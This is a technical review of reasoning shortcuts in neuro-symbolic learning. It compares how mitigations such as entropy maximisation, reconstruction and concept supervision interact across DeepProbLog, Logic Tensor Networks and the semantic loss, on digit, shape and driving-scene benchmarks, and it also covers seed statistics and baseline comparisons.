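With Logic Tensor Networks, adding reconstruction to entropy maximisation lowered concept F1 from 53.9 to 38.1 but raised label F1 from 81.9 to 97.9. The networks trained with entropy maximisation alone had not fitted the sums, while most of those trained with both mitigations had. In the run with the best label F1, the odd digits were correct and the even digits followed a shortcut. A map of this type has a concept F1 between 33 and 50. The lower concept F1 therefore reflects a change from a poorly trained network to a proper reasoning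 shortcut.

With one such map, which sends 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4, 6, 8, 2 and 4, a decoder that sees both predicted digits can still rebuild every training pair. The map also uses nine of the ten digit values, so its entropy penalty is only 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the true digits. Neither mitigation therefore penalizes a network much for learning this map, although it is uncertain whether these runs found it. Annotating a single even digit would exclude the map, and when the team added supervision, concept F1 rose to 98.5.

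DeepProbLog's problem was instead a failure of training. Its label F1 was 98.1 with entropy maximisation, 79.8 with reconstruction and 75.4 with both, the lowest in the grid. In the published run, the network used only three digits, even though both mitigations penalise collapse. It had failed to minimise the label loss and both mitigation losses, so the result is weak evidence about whether the two objectives are compatible.

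Tuning may explain why the entropy term hurt the semantic loss. Because the ratios between the strengths were fixed, the team could not raise supervision relative to the mitigations combined with it. Label F1 was also between 99.3 and 99.6 in every combination, so it gave almost no basis for selection.

### Pairs that conflict by construction

Some pairs of mitigations have losses that cannot both be minimized at the same time. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives two examples, smoothing with concept supervision and smoothing with reconstruction. Smoothing spreads probability over several concept vectors, whereas concept supervision favors certainty about the annotated concepts and reconstruction favors concepts that carry as much information as possible.

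If smoothing caps the probability of any digit at 0.9, the supervision loss on an annotated digit can't fall below −log 0.9, or about 0.11. During reconstruction, the decoder receives a digit drawn from the predicted probabilities, so it gets the wrong one at least 10% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, the decoder lacks about 0.54 of the 2.30 nats (units of information) needed to identify one of ten digits. Extra training can't recover this missing information unless the style variables also encode the digit, which would defeat the purpose of reconstruction.

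These pairs can still be useful despite the conflicts, because concept F1 depends only on the most probable digit, which can be correct on every image when the cap is 0.9. But the mitigation losses will stay above zero, so a high loss is not a sign that training has failed. Lowering the cap makes the conflict worse.

Smoothing and entropy maximisation have the opposite problem, because a network can satisfy both perfectly without learning anything. It can do so by giving every digit a probability of 0.1 on every image. Only the label loss penalises this solution.

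The overview also suggests pairing mitigations that do different jobs, such as prototypes and concept supervision. If a network mixes up the concepts of different objects and the objects cannot be processed separately, it suggests combining contrastive learning with concept supervision. Another option is to prevent collapse with entropy maximisation, contrastive learning or reconstruction, and rename the outputs after training. Renaming would turn the even-odd exchange on MNIST-EvenOdd into the correct solution, but it cannot separate digits that the network has merged.

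How much such a pair helps depends on the task. If one network reads both digits and must give each digit its own value, two maps fit MNIST-EvenOdd, and annotating 4 and 9 leaves one. Under the same constraints, if the label is only whether the sum is odd, 28,800 maps fit even when the training data covers every pair of digits, and the same annotations leave 576.

### Models that also learn the rules

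This parity task, MNIST-SumParity, is the main test in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. Most of the paper's experiments use models that receive no prior knowledge and learn the rules together with the concepts. Such a model can have a joint reasoning shortcut, in which it predicts the correct labels but learns incorrect concepts, incorrect rules or both.

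Learning the rules makes the problem much less constrained. On a version with four digits, the team counted 63 shortcuts with fixed rules and about 111,000 joint shortcuts. Most of these differ only in their rules for digit values that the model never predicts, and ignoring such differences leaves about 127. The paper gives the digits as 0 to 4, but 63 is the correct count for 0 to 3 if the model may also swap the two positions.

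These models' outputs have no preassigned names, so the team found the labels that best matched them to the true digits before computing concept F1. A model that distinguishes the digits perfectly but swaps their names therefore scores 100, and the scores are not comparable with those for MNIST-EvenOdd. The team also measured rule F1 by feeding the true concepts, renamed in the same way, into the learned rules.

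The mitigation experiments used a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then computes the label from them with a simple layer. Without mitigation, its F1 on MNIST-SumParity was 90 for labels, 9 for concepts and 54 for rules, the last about as good as guessing. The team then added entropy maximisation, reconstruction and contrastive learning, singly and all together, while increasing the number of annotated digits from none to all ten. The annotations improved both concepts and rules. The other three mitigations improved neither any further, even in combination, though contrastive learning reduced collapse both alone and in the combination. On Clevr, a set of rendered scenes with simple objects, the team tried only contrastive learning and saw similar trends.

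Collapse dropped, but concept F1 did not improve. A model that gave each digit its own output would have a concept F1 of 100 after the matching, so these models must still have mixed different digits in one output or split one digit over several, even though they used more of the available outputs.

This is only weak evidence against the combination. The team tuned each mitigation individually and set the reconstruction weight to 0.01, a tenth of the lowest value in its stated search range. The bottleneck model also includes a small entropy term by default, so the comparison may understate what entropy maximisation contributes.

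A smaller experiment shows a clear interaction between two types of supervision. The training set contained only pairs with two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The test set contained the missing pairs, an even digit followed by an odd one. The team annotated all the concepts, supervised the rules by giving them the true digits with the correct label, or did both:

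| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Label F1, training combinations | Rule F1, training combinations | Label F1, new combinations | Rule F1, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 99 | 55 | 1 | 47 |
| No | Yes | 99 | 56 | 1 | 58 |
| Yes | No | 97 | 88 | 40 | 31 |
| Yes | Yes | 97 | 95 | 97 | 69 |

For labels on new combinations, the interaction is 97 − 1 − 40 + 1 = 57 points. Here the theory explains the interaction, because correct rules don't help a model that applies them to wrong concepts, and a model with correct concepts can still learn the wrong rules for pairs that never occur in training. For example, the rule "the sum is odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits every training pair and fails on every new one. This may be why the label F1 without supervision is 1 and not closer to 50.

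The 97 is less impressive than it looks because all the new pairs have an odd sum, so a model that always answered "odd" would get every label right. Rule F1 on the same pairs averaged 69 with a spread of 27 across five seeds, so even full supervision did not reliably produce the intended rules.

Not every pair of changes interacts. The appendix compares bottleneck models on standard digit addition, with and without the entropy term, and with and without full supervision on 20% of the digit pairs. Rule F1 was 37 with neither, 100 with entropy alone, 2 with supervision alone and 67 with both. The interaction is 67 − 100 − 2 + 37 = 2, so the effects are almost additive. Surprisingly, the partial supervision lowered rule F1 by 35 points without the entropy term and by 33 points with it. Concept F1 for the same four models was 74, 99, 48 and 99, an interaction of 26. Whether two changes interact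 can therefore depend on the metric, even for the same runs.

### Designing a test of interactions

A full factorial grid includes every combination of the mitigations, including none. Three mitigations need eight settings, and the 2023 grid has all eight for each framework. That makes it more complete than most comparisons, but it has several gaps:

- The strengths were not free to change relative to each other in the combinations.
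- The tuning budgets were unequal, because a model without mitigation had no strength to tune.
- Every model was disentangled, so the grid can't show whether disentanglement interacts with anything.
- Concept supervision always covered the same two digits.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the 2023 experiments, including the combinations, and found the same pattern in concept accuracy as in concept F1. But they took their unmitigated scores from rsbench, whose DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks baselines include an entropy term. That term would distort any interaction computed with these scores as $F_0$. A new grid should have its own baseline, trained with every mitigation switched off.

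Jointly tuning three mitigations, each with six strengths plus zero, means testing 7³ = 343 settings, or 1,715 with five learning rates, before any repeats. Random search is more practical. For each of the eight combinations of mitigations, one could draw 30 random configurations, select one by the same rule, and retrain it with ten new seeds. This takes 240 + 80 = 320 runs per framework and gives every combination the same number of runs, including the baseline, which can use its runs to tune learning rates and other training settings. Ten mitigations have 1,024 possible combinations, but testing only the baseline, the ten single mitigations and the 45 pairs reduces this to 56.

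Estimating an interaction also takes more seeds than estimating a single effect, because four averages contribute to the error. If each setting has a spread of $s$ over $n$ runs, the standard error of the interaction is $2s/\sqrt{n}$. For an interaction of 10 points to be twice its standard error, about ten runs per setting are enough when the spread is 8. About 45 are needed when the spread is 16.7, as it is for Logic Tensor Networks with reconstruction and entropy maximisation. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and report the share of runs with correct concepts alongside the average F1.

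In the experiments with learned rules, the team trained the supervised models on concepts first and added the labels later, because learning both at once was difficult. One could compare this schedule with joint training on MNIST-EvenOdd, using concept supervision as the only mitigation. If supervising 4 and 9 first succeeded without an entropy term, much of the 87.9-point interaction would be due to the order of training.

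## Checking whether a result survives a change of framework or seed

Reconstruction with concept supervision gave a concept F1 of 61.5 with the semantic loss but only 1.9 with DeepProbLog, although both frameworks have the same definite shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd. Comparing mitigations requires knowing how much of such a gap is due to the framework, to other details of the set-up, and to chance variation across the ten random seeds.

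### Why the same mitigation acts differently

DeepProbLog computes every label prediction from the concepts. The network can make a sum more probable only by changing the digit probabilities, so anything that disturbs the digit predictions also disturbs the label predictions.

With the semantic loss, the predicted label can depend on information that the predicted concepts don't contain. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, its separate label layer took the raw scores for both digits as input. If a network scores 5 highest for both 2s and 8s, but scores 9 higher on 8s than on 2s, it predicts the concept 5 for both, yet the label layer can still tell 2s from 8s.

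The predicted digits don't have to add up to the predicted label, and in the published run without mitigation they sometimes didn't. The proof that the frameworks share their shortcuts assumes a label layer that reads definite concepts, whereas this one reads raw scores. A simple check is to apply the rules to the most probable concepts and compute a second label F1. If the layer scores 99 and the rules score 60, many of the predicted labels don't follow from those concepts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* makes a related distinction by scoring the network's raw concepts separately from those that a symbolic decoder chooses to match the predicted label.

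The losses also differ in scale, so the same mitigation strength has different effects. For the network that has collapsed onto 3, 5 and 7, DeepProbLog's probability $q$ of reading an annotated 4 correctly settles at $w/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the strength of supervision. The same calculation for the other two frameworks gives

$$q_{\text{semantic loss}}=\frac{w}{\mu+w},\qquad q_{\text{LTN}}=\min(w,1)$$

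where $\mu$ is the weight of the semantic loss and LTN stands for Logic Tensor Networks with product logic. DeepProbLog's label loss grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, while the fuzzy loss is just $q$ and never exceeds 1. At $w=1$, DeepProbLog reads half the probability correctly, while Logic Tensor Networks switch to the correct reading completely and break the sums.

This may be why concept supervision interfered with the training of Logic Tensor Networks at ordinary strengths (the team chose a weight of 0.01 instead, at which $q$ is only 1%). It may also be why reconstruction lowered this framework's label F1 by 22 points and entropy maximisation lowered it by 16. For the semantic loss, a small $\mu$ allows the annotated digits to change while the separate layer keeps the labels correct. This is consistent with the published run in which the network learned little besides the 4s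 and 9s.

### When fuzzy logic penalises a mixture

Fuzzy logic also treats uncertainty differently. Marconato and colleagues show this with the rule "A or B". One definite solution turns on only A, and another turns on only B. Now mix them, using the A solution with probability $p$ and the B solution with probability $1-p$. Every outcome satisfies the rule, so its probability is 1. Logic Tensor Networks receive only the separate values $p$ and $1-p$, and compute

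$$p+(1-p)-p(1-p)=1-p+p^2$$

At $p=0.5$ the degree of satisfaction is 0.75. It reaches 1 only when $p$ is 0 or 1, so training favours a definite choice.

However, DeepProbLog and the semantic loss can't represent this mixture either, because they predict A and B independently. With independent probabilities of $p$ and $1-p$, the chance that both are off is $p(1-p)$, so they also give the rule a probability of $1-p+p^2$. The frameworks differ when A and B are two values of the same concept, such as "the digit is 1" and "the digit is 2". These exclude each other, so the rule's probability is their sum, which is 1, while the fuzzy degree is still $1-p+p^2$.

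This happens in the product task of MNIST-AddMul, where a 2 appears only beside a 0. If the network reads the 0 correctly, DeepProbLog gives the product 0 a probability of 1, however the network spreads its probability over readings of the 2. If the network spreads it evenly over ten digits, the fuzzy degree is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. A shortcut-aware network would stay uncertain about the 2, but the fuzzy loss penalises that uncertainty.

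The choice of fuzzy operator also affects results. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* compares several on standard digit addition. Average digit accuracy over ten runs was 91.7% when "and" multiplied the two degrees and 82.9% when it took the smaller one (the Gödel operator). A network that reads each digit separately has no shortcuts on this task, so the gap comes from how well the network trains with each operator. The Gödel operator passes a training signal only to the smaller of the two degrees.

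The same paper's results on MNIST-Half show that a comparison of frameworks can mix shortcuts with failed training. On the original task, digit accuracy was 41.1% for NeurASP, a framework that uses a logic solver, 19.1% for both the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and 0.2% for DeepProbLog. Every fitting map reads 0 and 1 correctly, and those two digits make up 41.2% of the 0s to 4s in the standard MNIST test set, so NeurASP's score is what we would expect if every run learned a shortcut. The 0s alone make up 19.1%, so the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored the same as a network that always answers 0. DeepProbLog did not learn even 0 and 1, the digits that the labels determine.

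Adding the pair 0 + 2 leaves only the correct map. NeurASP's accuracy then rose to 97.4%, while the other three scores did not change. Those three results are evidence about training under the paper's settings, which included only five passes through the data, but weak evidence about resistance to shortcuts.

### Two baselines for the same task

Two papers report DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-EvenOdd, nominally without mitigation. Both use 6,720 training pairs and ten runs, but they rank the frameworks in opposite orders by label F1:

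| | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog: label F1 | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 94 ± 4 |
| DeepProbLog: concept F1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 6 ± 8 |
| Logic Tensor Networks: label F1 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 66 ± 10 |
| Logic Tensor Networks: concept F1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 5 ± 6 |
| Entropy term | None | Weight 1 for DeepProbLog, 10 for Logic Tensor Networks |
| Fuzzy "and" | Product | Gödel |
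| Listed concept extractor | One digit at a time, 10 outputs | Both digits together, 20 outputs |
| Learning-rate decay | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Random variation between runs can't explain the reversal. The difference in label F1 is nearly five standard errors for DeepProbLog and about ten for Logic Tensor Networks.

The entropy term is the most likely cause. When the 2023 paper added entropy maximisation, DeepProbLog's label F1 rose to 98.1 and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell to 81.9, reversing their order in the same direction as between the two papers. But entropy maximisation also raised the concept F1 of Logic Tensor Networks to 53.9 in 2023, whereas the 2024 score was 5 with a collapse of 0.70, so something else must have differed.

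One candidate is the sign of the entropy term. The 2024 appendix describes the term as encouraging diverse concepts, but the printed formula adds the entropy itself to a loss that training minimises, which would reward collapse. This may be only a misprint, since networks also collapsed onto three digits in 2023 without any entropy term. Anyone reusing these baselines should check the sign in the code.

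The Gödel operator is another candidate. Suppose the rule for a sum of 10 uses the product version of "or" to combine the nine pairs of digits that add up to 10. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 on every image then satisfies the rule to degree $1-0.9^9$, or 0.61, with a Gödel "and", but only to degree $1-0.99^9$, or 0.09, with a product "and". The Gödel version therefore gives a much higher score to a prediction that contains no information.

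It is less clear which extractor the 2024 baselines used. According to the 2024 appendix, these models process each digit individually, but the network in its table takes the full 28 × 56 image. The last layer needs 2,688 inputs, which a single digit image would not produce. The layers match those of the 2023 network that processes both digits together. The listed network has about 218,000 parameters, compared with 680,000 for the 2023 network that processes each digit separately. If the table is right, the 2024 baselines also lack disentanglement, and far more than 36 maps fit the training data.

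DeepProbLog's published 2024 concept F1 has a mean of 6 and a spread of 8 over ten runs. When both digits share one network, every map that fits the sums scores either 0 or at least 33, and ten such scores with a mean of 6 would have a spread of at least 12. Some runs must therefore have scored between 0 and 33, either because they did not fit all the sums or because the extractor could treat the left and right digits differently.

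A small experiment could separate these causes for Logic Tensor Networks. It would test every combination of the two extractors and the two versions of "and", with and without an entropy term, using the same training schedule. With ten seeds for each of the eight settings, that takes 80 runs.

Until someone does this, a baseline from one paper can't serve as the comparison for a mitigation tested in another. For example, a new method for Logic Tensor Networks with a label F1 of 90 would score 24 points above the 2024 baseline but 8 points below the 2023 one. A fair comparison requires rerunning the baseline in the same code, with the same extractor and tuning budget, and reporting the published score beside the reproduced one. In both papers, however, neither framework learned the digits, since concept F1 averaged 6 or less in all four cases.

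### Reading the spread across seeds

Seeds matter because many tasks have several equally good solutions. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that a model with independent concept predictions ends up with one of them, even though no evidence favors it over the others. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog can't blend two of the 36 maps that fit without making some correct sums less probable, so each successful run must end at one of them. The random start and the order of the data help determine which one.

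The widest spread in the 2023 grid for this task is 38.1 ± 16.7, for Logic Tensor Networks with reconstruction and entropy maximisation. DeepProbLog with reconstruction and supervision had 1.9 ± 4.4, a spread more than twice its mean. To see what can produce such a result, take ten invented scores, nine of 0.5 and one of 14.5:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{9\times0.5+14.5}{10}=1.9,\qquad \text{spread}=\sqrt{\frac{9\times1.4^2+12.6^2}{9}}\approx4.4$$

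The mean is almost four times the median of 0.5, and it doesn't show that only one run partly escaped the shortcut. Publishing all ten scores would take one line and show whether the real runs followed this pattern.

Even when a paper reports only a mean and a standard deviation, readers can work out limits on the individual runs. Among ten scores, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. The best DeepProbLog run in this setting therefore scored at most about 15, and the best Logic Tensor Networks run, where the mean and standard deviation were 38.1 ± 16.7, scored below 90.

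If 95 counts as success, the same limit gives the number of successful runs in most of the 2023 grid. All ten runs succeeded for Logic Tensor Networks with entropy maximisation and supervision, with or without reconstruction, and for DeepProbLog with all three remedies. The number is less certain for DeepProbLog with only entropy maximisation and supervision, which scored 88.0 ± 6.3. If five of those runs had reached 95, the other five would have averaged 81 or less, and the spread would have been at least 7. So at most four succeeded, although a mean of 88 suggests that most came close. No run succeeded in any other setting.

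A small spread can be informative too. On the parity of four bits, Bortolotti and colleagues report that DeepProbLog had a concept accuracy of 51% with a spread of 6 over five seeds. They interpret an accuracy near 50% as a lack of preference between the correct solution and the shortcut, but the spread would have been around 50 if some runs had read every bit correctly and others had reversed every bit. Each run probably misread about half of its bits, which is possible because each position had its own network and flipping any two of the four bits preserves the parity.

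### How many runs are enough

The most useful summary is a count of runs by outcome: correct concepts, correct labels with wrong concepts, and labels the model failed to fit. An average concept F1 of 50 could mean that half the runs succeeded or that every run learned half the digits, and these cases need different remedies. The thresholds that separate the outcomes need to be fixed in advance. For the semantic loss, the labels in this count should come from applying the rules to the predicted concepts.

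A count also makes the remaining uncertainty easy to calculate. Suppose the true chance of a shortcut is $r$ and none of $n$ independent runs has one. The largest $r$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30 runs it gives an upper bound of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. On the experimental evidence alone, the 0% shortcut rates for disentangled networks on XOR and digit addition are therefore compatible with a true rate near one in ten. Ruling out shortcuts there depends on the counting argument. For ten runs the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact 26%, and for five runs the exact value is 45%.

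By the same rule, a mitigation that fails in all ten runs might still succeed about a quarter of the time. It is also hard to tell two mitigations apart with ten runs each. If one never succeeds, the other needs at least five successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided exact test.

Comparing results seed by seed can get more out of the same number of runs. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on rsbench's arithmetic tasks with ten seeds per task and counted predictions with wrong digits but the right label. All 94 occurred where the product was 0, because once one digit is correctly read as 0, the other doesn't affect the product. Such errors can happen by chance, so Xu estimated how many there would be if each model misread its digits independently at its own error rates. The estimate was 6.2 per seed, compared with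 9.4 observed, and the observed number was higher for all ten seeds. If each seed were equally likely to fall above or below its estimate, all ten would fall above it about once in a thousand times.

Xu also repeated the experiment with a separate network for each digit. The models made 101 such errors, again all where the product was 0, so the pattern held after a change of architecture as well as a change of seed.

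None of this helps if a paper leaves out some of its runs. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), which presents a new framework, points out that the published score for Logic Tensor Networks on digit addition averages the ten best of 15 runs. Its own score averages all 15. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best ten raises the mean by about half a standard deviation. The effect could be much larger in a study of shortcuts. If five of the 15 runs learned wrong concepts and the ten best were chosen by concept score, the published average would include none of those five.

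## Moving from digits to shapes and driving scenes

In the digit tasks, each image shows one object, and its annotation is almost always right. A street scene contains many overlapping objects. Some of its concepts describe the whole scene, and people often disagree about them. Results on digits may therefore not apply to driving.

### DeepProbLog on real dashcam frames

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested two mitigations on BDD-OIA, the set of real driving frames with 21 binary concepts and four actions. They used only DeepProbLog because their other two frameworks don't guarantee predictions consistent with the traffic rules. An object detector, trained on other annotated images, and a further pretrained layer turned each frame into 2,048 numbers. A five-layer network then predicted all 21 concepts from these numbers.

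The main text describes all models after the first experiment as disentangled, but according to the appendix this network predicts the concepts together. The results are therefore for a model without disentanglement, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, no mitigation | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog + entropy maximisation | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
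| DeepProbLog + concept supervision | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog + both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Frozen extractor, trained only on concepts | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

Concept supervision lowered label F1 by about three points and raised concept F1 by about 21. Lucky seeds don't explain the gain, because given the published mean and spread, none of the ten runs without mitigation can have scored above 57 on concept F1.

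The frozen extractor helps explain the drop in label F1 under supervision. The team trained it on the concept annotations alone and then applied the rules to its predictions, so the labels could not influence the concepts. Its label F1 was 6.6 points below that of DeepProbLog without mitigation. Those extra points must have come from concept predictions that differ from what the extractor learned from the annotations, so the shortcut probably produced some of the label F1 that seems to be lost with supervision. Combining supervision with label training gave a label F1 3.4 points higher than the frozen extractor's, at almost the same concept F1.

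Entropy maximisation and concept supervision also combined differently than on MNIST-EvenOdd, where their interaction was +87.9 points for DeepProbLog. Here it is 61.7 − 48.1 − 60.5 + 39.4 = −7.5 points, with a standard error of about 2. Once the model had concept supervision, the entropy term added only 1.2 points. One likely reason is that supervision had already brought concept F1 close to the most these features and annotations allow.

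CBM-AUC, which Yoshihide Sawada and Keigo Nakamura designed for this task, scored higher than supervised DeepProbLog on both measures. It learns extra concepts without annotations, and a linear layer predicts the actions from all the concepts. This gives it more freedom to fit the labels, but nothing guarantees that the predicted actions satisfy the rules.

Marconato and colleagues tried only three strengths for each mitigation (0.1, 1 and 5) and chose among them by label F1. The three-for-21 trade-off between labels and concepts therefore applies to one strength of concept supervision, and a different strength might give a better or worse result.

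### Why supervision failed on left turns

The published confusion matrices compare complete concept vectors for each action. Without mitigation, DeepProbLog mapped all the true vectors for some actions to a single predicted vector. Supervision moved the predictions much closer to the diagonal for every action except turning left.

The cause was that many frames have annotations that contradict their labels. Under the rules, a left turn needs at least one of three enabling concepts (a left-turn lane, a green light for turning left, or a car ahead that is turning left) and the absence of three blocking concepts, such as an obstacle on the left. Many frames labelled "turn left" are annotated as having none of the enabling concepts.

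A small calculation shows what DeepProbLog does with such a frame. Let $p_1,p_2,p_3$ be the probabilities of the enabling concepts, and let $u=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ be the probability that at least one is present. The label loss contributes $-\log u$. If the supervision loss has strength $w$ and adds up over concepts, it contributes

$$-w\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log(1-p_i)=-w\log(1-u)$$

The sum of the two losses is smallest at $u=1/(1+w)$. At a strength of $w=1$, the network therefore gives a probability of one half that at least one of the three enabling concepts is present. If the three are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.21, so each is predicted as absent. This fits the published result, in which every version of DeepProbLog predicted these concepts as absent. More training would not help, because no concept prediction satisfies both losses.

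Useful annotations seem scarce, judging by the published concept counts. The three enabling concepts for left turns have 1,404 positive annotations in total, compared with 12,264 for right turns. However, the same list has 5,255 frames with a rider and only 233 with a car, which is implausible for city traffic. Some rows may have the wrong names, so it would be safer to recount them from the data before planning an experiment.

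If the test annotations contain the same errors, they also distort the measurement. A network that correctly recognises a left-turn lane loses concept F1 wherever the annotator missed the lane. The scores near 60 may reflect these errors as well as the difficulty of the images.

### How far annotation can go

Even perfect annotations of all 16,082 training frames would cover at most 1.4% of the concept combinations that the rules allow. In the team's count of shortcuts, the rules allow 288 combinations of the nine concepts for moving forward and stopping, and 64 combinations of the six concepts for each turn, which makes 288 × 64 × 64, or about 1.2 million, in total. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires annotating all the combinations.

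The number of shortcuts is correspondingly large. The figure of about $10^{691}$ for moving forward and stopping grows to about $10^{903}$ when one multiplies in the 2023 appendix's counts for the two turns:

$$7^7\cdot280^{280}\cdot\left(7^7\cdot57^{57}\right)^2$$

To reduce the work of human annotation, one can use a large pretrained model to produce the annotations, or have people annotate fewer frames. The overview warns that pretrained models make mistakes even on basic concepts, and these mistakes would then enter the training data. To choose what people annotate, one can train several models and request annotations for the concepts on which their predictions differ. According to the overview, this works better than using the uncertainty of a single model, which often assigns high confidence to wrong concepts.

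The choice of which concepts people annotate also matters. Confusing a traffic sign with another obstacle may never change a decision, while confusing a pedestrian with a red light could be fatal in the ambulance example. The average over 21 concepts weights both errors equally. If the published count of 163 frames with a person is right, and those frames are spread evenly over the data, the test set contains only about 30 of them. A comparison should therefore report the score for "person" separately, with its uncertainty.

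### Why reconstruction and disentanglement are harder

Reconstruction works on digits because the value of a digit determines most of its shape. A BDD-OIA frame has 1280 × 720 pixels, and 21 yes-or-no concepts describe very little of it. The decoder needs the style variables to reconstruct the buildings, the weather and the color of every car, and these variables can easily encode a pedestrian too. Even if they don't, a distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that omitting the pedestrian barely changes the reconstruction loss.

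According to the overview, rebuilding a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which can't be done from raw pixels alone. Bounding boxes or segmentation masks could help with objects, but "the road is clear" and "there is no lane on the left" describe absences, which have no outline to rebuild. The decoder could instead rebuild the 2,048 detector features, which would take less computation, but these features, like pixels, describe much more than the 21 concepts.

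Disentanglement has a related problem. A detector can crop out a pedestrian or a traffic light, but whether the car can follow the traffic ahead depends on several objects and their positions. The detector also usually needs training on images in which people have marked pedestrians, so the annotation work moves to another data set instead of going away.

### Five architectures on shapes and rendered scenes

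The 2024 experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues include the Kandinsky task, which rsbench calls Kand-Logic, and SDD-OIA, the rendered counterpart of BDD-OIA. They compare five architectures rather than mitigations, so they show how widespread poor concepts are but not which remedy works.

Besides DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, the team trained three models without built-in rules. The concept bottleneck model, which learns a linear layer from concepts to labels, received a few concept annotations: 20 examples on Kand-Logic and about 700 on SDD-OIA. The plain neural network predicts labels directly from the image. The CLIP model does the same from the output of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. All scores are averages over ten seeds:

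| Model | Kand-Logic: label F1 | Kand-Logic: concept F1 | Kand-Logic: collapse | SDD-OIA: label F1 | SDD-OIA: concept F1 | SDD-OIA: collapse | SDD-OIA: label F1, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 ± 15 | 25 ± 9 | 0.69 | 80 ± 1 | 49 ± 3 | 0.86 | 62 ± 9 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 77 ± 9 | 35 ± 4 | 0.00 | 82 ± 4 | 46 ± 4 | 0.81 | 72 ± 6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 36 ± 4 | 59 ± 1 | 0.00 | 60 ± 12 | 61 ± 4 | 0.68 | 45 ± 5 |
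| Plain neural network | 72 ± 8 | 33 ± 1 | 0.17 | 93 ± 18 | 44 ± 2 | 0.43 | 47 ± 19 |
| CLIP | 99 ± 1 | 32 ± 1 | 0.00 | 90 ± 9 | 43 ± 4 | 0.23 | 81 ± 6 |

In Kand-Logic, each input consists of three pictures with three shapes each. The label is positive if all three pictures have the same pattern of colors (all equal, exactly two equal, or all different) or all three have the same pattern of shapes. The rule doesn't depend on any particular color, so a network can rename the three colors in any of 3! = 6 ways without changing a label. It can also rename the shapes in 6 ways and swap the roles of color and shape. At least 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 maps therefore fit even complete data, although DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks received each object separately, cropped by its bounding box.

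With three possible values per concept, random guessing gives a concept F1 of about 33. A network that tells every color and shape apart but names them at random also averages about 33. Logic Tensor Networks scored 35, but they derive the label from the predicted concepts alone, so their label F1 of 77 suggests that the concepts carried useful information under the wrong names. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was lower still, probably because it had collapsed.

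Collapse cannot be compared fairly between the two frameworks, because the Logic Tensor Networks on Kand-Logic used an entropy term with a weight of 0.8, while the listed settings for DeepProbLog include none. The zero collapse in the Logic Tensor Networks also suggests that the wrong sign on the entropy term in the 2024 appendix is a misprint, since a term that rewarded collapse would be unlikely to produce networks that use every value.

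According to the listed settings, neither framework used an entropy term on SDD-OIA, so those two rows can serve as baselines for a future test of mitigations. The plain network's 93 ± 18 is harder to interpret, because a single failed run could account for the whole spread. Nine runs at 99 and one at 42, for example, would produce these figures.

### What a network with no information would score

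The concept scores on SDD-OIA look higher than those on Kand-Logic, but the scales differ. Suppose a concept is absent from a share $a$ of the frames, and a network always answers "absent". Its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$ for "absent" and 0 for "present". If the score averages these two values, the network gets

$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

In one of the tests in the 2024 appendix, the measured concepts were almost the same for every scene, with a collapse of 0.99, an accuracy of 74% and an F1 of 42. With $a=0.74$, the formula gives 43, so rsbench very probably averages in this way. A network can therefore reach a concept F1 of about 42 on SDD-OIA without using the image. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored only seven and four points above that, although their label F1 was 80 or more.

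The 2023 scores on BDD-OIA may follow the same convention. If they do, and the published counts are right, always answering "absent" would score about 47. The entropy term's gain from 39.4 to 48.1 would then only move the network from below this constant baseline to about 1 point above it, and supervision's 60.5 would be about 13 points above it. Every comparison on driving scenes should include this baseline, which takes a few lines of code.

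### Does CLIP show that concepts don't matter?

Under the ambulance rules, the CLIP model still had the highest label F1 of the five models (81), despite having the lowest concept F1 (43). The concept bottleneck had the highest concept F1 and the lowest label F1. Someone who cares about performance in new situations might reasonably object that a good pretrained image model helps more than correct concepts.

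The test differs between the models, which is one problem with this conclusion. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks can apply the ambulance rules to the concepts they have already learned, but the CLIP model has no rules to replace. Unless it received extra training, its score measures how well its ordinary predictions match the correct actions under the new rules. The two sets of rules often require the same action, so a model with no information about emergencies can still be right on many scenes. One could check how many by applying the original rules to the true concepts and scoring the result against the ambulance labels. If that also gave about 81, CLIP's score would show good recognition of scenes but no adaptation to the new rules.

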